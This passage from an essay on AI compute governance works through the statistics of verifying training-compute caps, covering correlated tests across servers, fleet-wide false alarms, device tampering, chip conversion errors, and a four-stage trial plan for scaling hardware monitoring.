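A company could cheat by splitting a large job into many small ones with harmless labels. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect this. The links between jobs in Dean and Larsen's log would help if the company recorded them honestly.

An error of 6% may still be acceptable for a cap on research. A company that reported 15% and actually used 21% would be doing 40% more capabilities work than allowed, but 21% is still less than a third of the 66% in the first example. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. Hidden work would shorten that delay without eliminating it. A ban on training runs above the EU threshold requires an error below 0.3%,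 so an error of 6% would be far too large.

### A thousand tests on two servers

Nobody has tested the 6% figure, and a small pilot could not test it just by repeating its trials. Suppose Lucid's two servers detect a staged violation 1,000 times out of 1,000. By the rule of three, the true miss rate is at most 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But the rule assumes independent tests, and tests on the same server share its chips, sensors, wiring and software.

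Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, *ρ*, between the results of two tests on the same server. If *ρ* is 0, each test provides fresh information. If it is 1, every test on a server gives the same result as the first. When each server undergoes *m* of the *n* tests, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With two servers, *m* is 500. If *ρ* is only 0.05, the divisor is about 26, and the 1,000 tests count as about 39. The upper limit on the miss rate rises from 0.3% to about 8%.

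Running more tests on those servers hardly helps. As *m* grows, the result approaches 40, the number of servers divided by *ρ*, so even a million tests could not bring the limit below 7.5%. Spreading the same 1,000 tests over more servers is much more effective.

| Servers | Tests on each | Equivalent independent tests | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 39 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 168 | 1.8% |
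| 100 | 10 | 690 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The servers should also be in different buildings, because servers in one building share a power supply, a network and a maintenance crew. 1,000 tests on 1,000 servers in one building count as only about 91 independent tests if results from different servers have a correlation of just 0.01, and the limit is then 3.3%.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption. If a pilot detects every violation, its results don't vary, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation. But detectors usually produce a score before they raise an alarm, and the organizers can check whether scores from the same server are more alike than scores from different servers. A pilot should therefore publish the scores as well as the number of detections.

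### False alarms across a fleet

A cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers with eight chips each. If the system checks each server once a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces 125 false alarms a day. If each alarm takes an investigator an hour to explain, the cluster needs 16 investigators working eight-hour days. A fleet of a million chips would need about 156 investigators. No treaty organization could keep up if each alarm needed an investigation like METR's at OpenAI.

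Judging chips more often produces more false alarms. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. That rate is very uncertain, but it would have to be much lower to be usable on a fleet of that size.

The parties might decide to tolerate one false alarm a month across the 12,500 servers, or one per 375,000 server-days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, a trial needs three times as many server-days without a false alarm, or about 1.1 million. The trial would take about 1,500 years on two servers, 31 years on a hundred, and 90 days on the whole cluster.

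The 90 days don't depend on the size of the cluster. If a fleet ten times as large is also allowed only one false alarm a month, the trial needs ten times as many server-days, but the fleet provides them ten times as fast. The full fleet is therefore the only practical place to demonstrate a very low fleet-wide rate.

Another approach is to tolerate individual alarms and look for unusual totals, because a large hidden run would involve many servers at once. On a day with no hidden training, the 12,500 servers produce about 125 alarms. If the alarms are independent, the total typically varies by about 11. Suppose the host uses 6% of the cluster, or 750 servers, for hidden training, and the system detects 90% of them. The total rises to about 790, far more than chance would explain.

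This works much less well if innocent causes set off many alarms together. A software update might change the power readings of every server on the same morning. If the correlation between servers' false alarms is 0.05, the typical variation rises from 11 to about 280. A jump of 670 is then less than two and a half times the typical variation, and a host could blame it on the update. A pilot on two servers can't measure how alarms cluster across thousands. The organizers need a larger trial that runs through several updates and records when the host made each one.

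### What carries over and what changes

Some pilot results apply to a fleet of any size, but others grow with the number of devices, and some effects don't appear in a small test at all.

| How a result changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Carries over if the equipment and software stay the same | Whether a commitment matches its record; whether a known attack defeats a device; the most a single verdict can leak |
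| Grows with the number of devices | False alarms, repairs, installation work, total leakage, opportunities to tamper |
| Appears only at scale | Conversion between chip types, checks on thousands of installations, flaws shared across the fleet, constant maintenance |

Lucid Computing calls the step from two servers to 100,000 chips "unsolved" and expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and making sure they are correctly installed. With eight chips and two devices per server, a 100,000-chip cluster needs 25,000 devices. If the host tampers with 100 of them, inspectors must check about 570 devices for a 90% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with, according to the sampling formula used for nuclear material. Experts can spend days examining every device on two servers, but at scale, ordinary technicians need a test for tampering that takes minutes. The red team should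 try to fool that test.

Maintenance then undoes some of the checks, and a host could use any repair to insert a tampered part. At the failure rate in the network-tap proposal, a 100,000-chip cluster would have 48 hardware failures a day, while 16 chips would have about four in Lucid's 18 months. A pilot can examine each repair individually, but a large cluster needs a routine for opening servers, replacing parts and resealing devices dozens of times a day.

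Converting different types of chip to a common unit creates errors in the log even when nobody tampers with it. Dean and Larsen's example log contains chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Suppose a company counts one newer chip as two H100s, but for training it does the work of 2.5 H100s. If the company ran all its capabilities research on the newer chips, it could do 25% more than the log shows without making a false entry. Auditors should calculate the conversion ratios separately for each kind of work, or use the ratio least favorable to the company.

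Some logs don't record the type of chip. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page reports about 810,000 GPU-hours for the year so far on a research cluster, but the accounting software doesn't distinguish between models of GPU. Such records are adequate for a rough estimate of cloud costs, but an auditor could not use them to check a cap.

A flaw that every device shares is more dangerous than faults that occur separately. If one device in 100 fails at random, the verifier loses reliable readings from about 1,000 of 100,000 chips, scattered across the building. If all the devices run the same software and someone finds a way to forge its readings, the verifier can lose reliable readings from all 100,000. Installing two different designs would limit the damage, but the red team would have to test both.

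Wide coverage also doesn't make a measurement more precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes a tracking tool that covers 100,000 chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology says such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Checks this coarse could help detect chips smuggled abroad, but not chips moved to an unreported building across town.

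### Four stages, each with a test to pass

A trial could grow in stages, with the parties setting the requirements for each stage before it begins. The numbers below are examples for a system that judges each server once a day.

| Stage | Size and time | What it must show before the next |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | 2 servers, up to 18 months | A red team with full documentation can no longer falsify a claim, including with attacks held back for the final version |
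| Several sites | 100 servers in at least five buildings, six months | 1,000 staged violations detected; no false alarms in 18,000 server-days |
| One cluster | 12,500 servers, three months or more | At most one false alarm a month; the red team can't exploit installation or repairs |
| Whole company | All owned and rented chips, one year | Auditors can reliably find hidden work as small as the agreement's significant amount |

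The bench stage is meant to find design flaws while they are still easy to fix. Its two servers provide too little independent evidence for a headline detection rate, so the stage should not produce one.

In the second stage, 1,000 detections spread evenly over 100 servers would show that the miss rate is at most about 0.4%, if results from different servers are nearly independent. Running for 18,000 server-days without a false alarm would show that there is at most one per 6,000 server-days, or about two a day in the full cluster. That would be manageable enough to justify paying for the next stage. The sites should use several types of chip, and at least one site should have an uncooperative host.

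In the third stage, the parties have to fit the equipment to every server in the cluster. If only 1% of servers carry sensors and the host knows which ones, it can put the hidden work on the others. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended building a fully verifiable data center, which would be a good place for this stage. But engineers can design a new building around the equipment, while most of the world's chips are in buildings that would need retrofitting. The parties should therefore also test the equipment in an existing data center before they apply the results to such buildings.

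The company-wide stage would test the 6% estimate directly. A red team would add false labels to a copy of the company's log, delete jobs from it and alter its conversion ratios. Auditors would receive this copy, while a neutral party kept the correct version. The red team would also arrange some real hidden work to test whether sensors and suppliers' bills would expose it, which editing the log can't test. The auditors would then estimate how much capabilities work the company did, and the neutral party would calculate the error in their estimate.

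The organizers should report the largest amount the red team could hide with less than a 90% chance of discovery, rather than an average error. To support the 6% figure with 95% confidence, the auditors would have to find a hidden 6% in 29 out of 29 independent exercises. Twenty-nine exercises with one audit team at one company would not be independent, so the organizers would need several teams and companies.

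Companies can begin keeping accounts before they finish the hardware stages. Logging needs little new equipment, and auditors could start comparing logs with suppliers' bills while engineers are still testing sensors on two servers. Until the sensors are ready, the reports should state a wider margin of error. The shortage of qualified auditors may last longer. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's SB 813 aims to certify independent AI verifiers only by 2028, a year after the cap in Larsen and Dean's estimate would begin.

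If the red team defeats the system at any stage, the engineers should test the repair on the bench before installing it across a cluster. A few weeks of bench testing may be enough for a change to one device, but a change to the software on every device should also go back through the second stage, because a mistake in it could affect the whole fleet at once.
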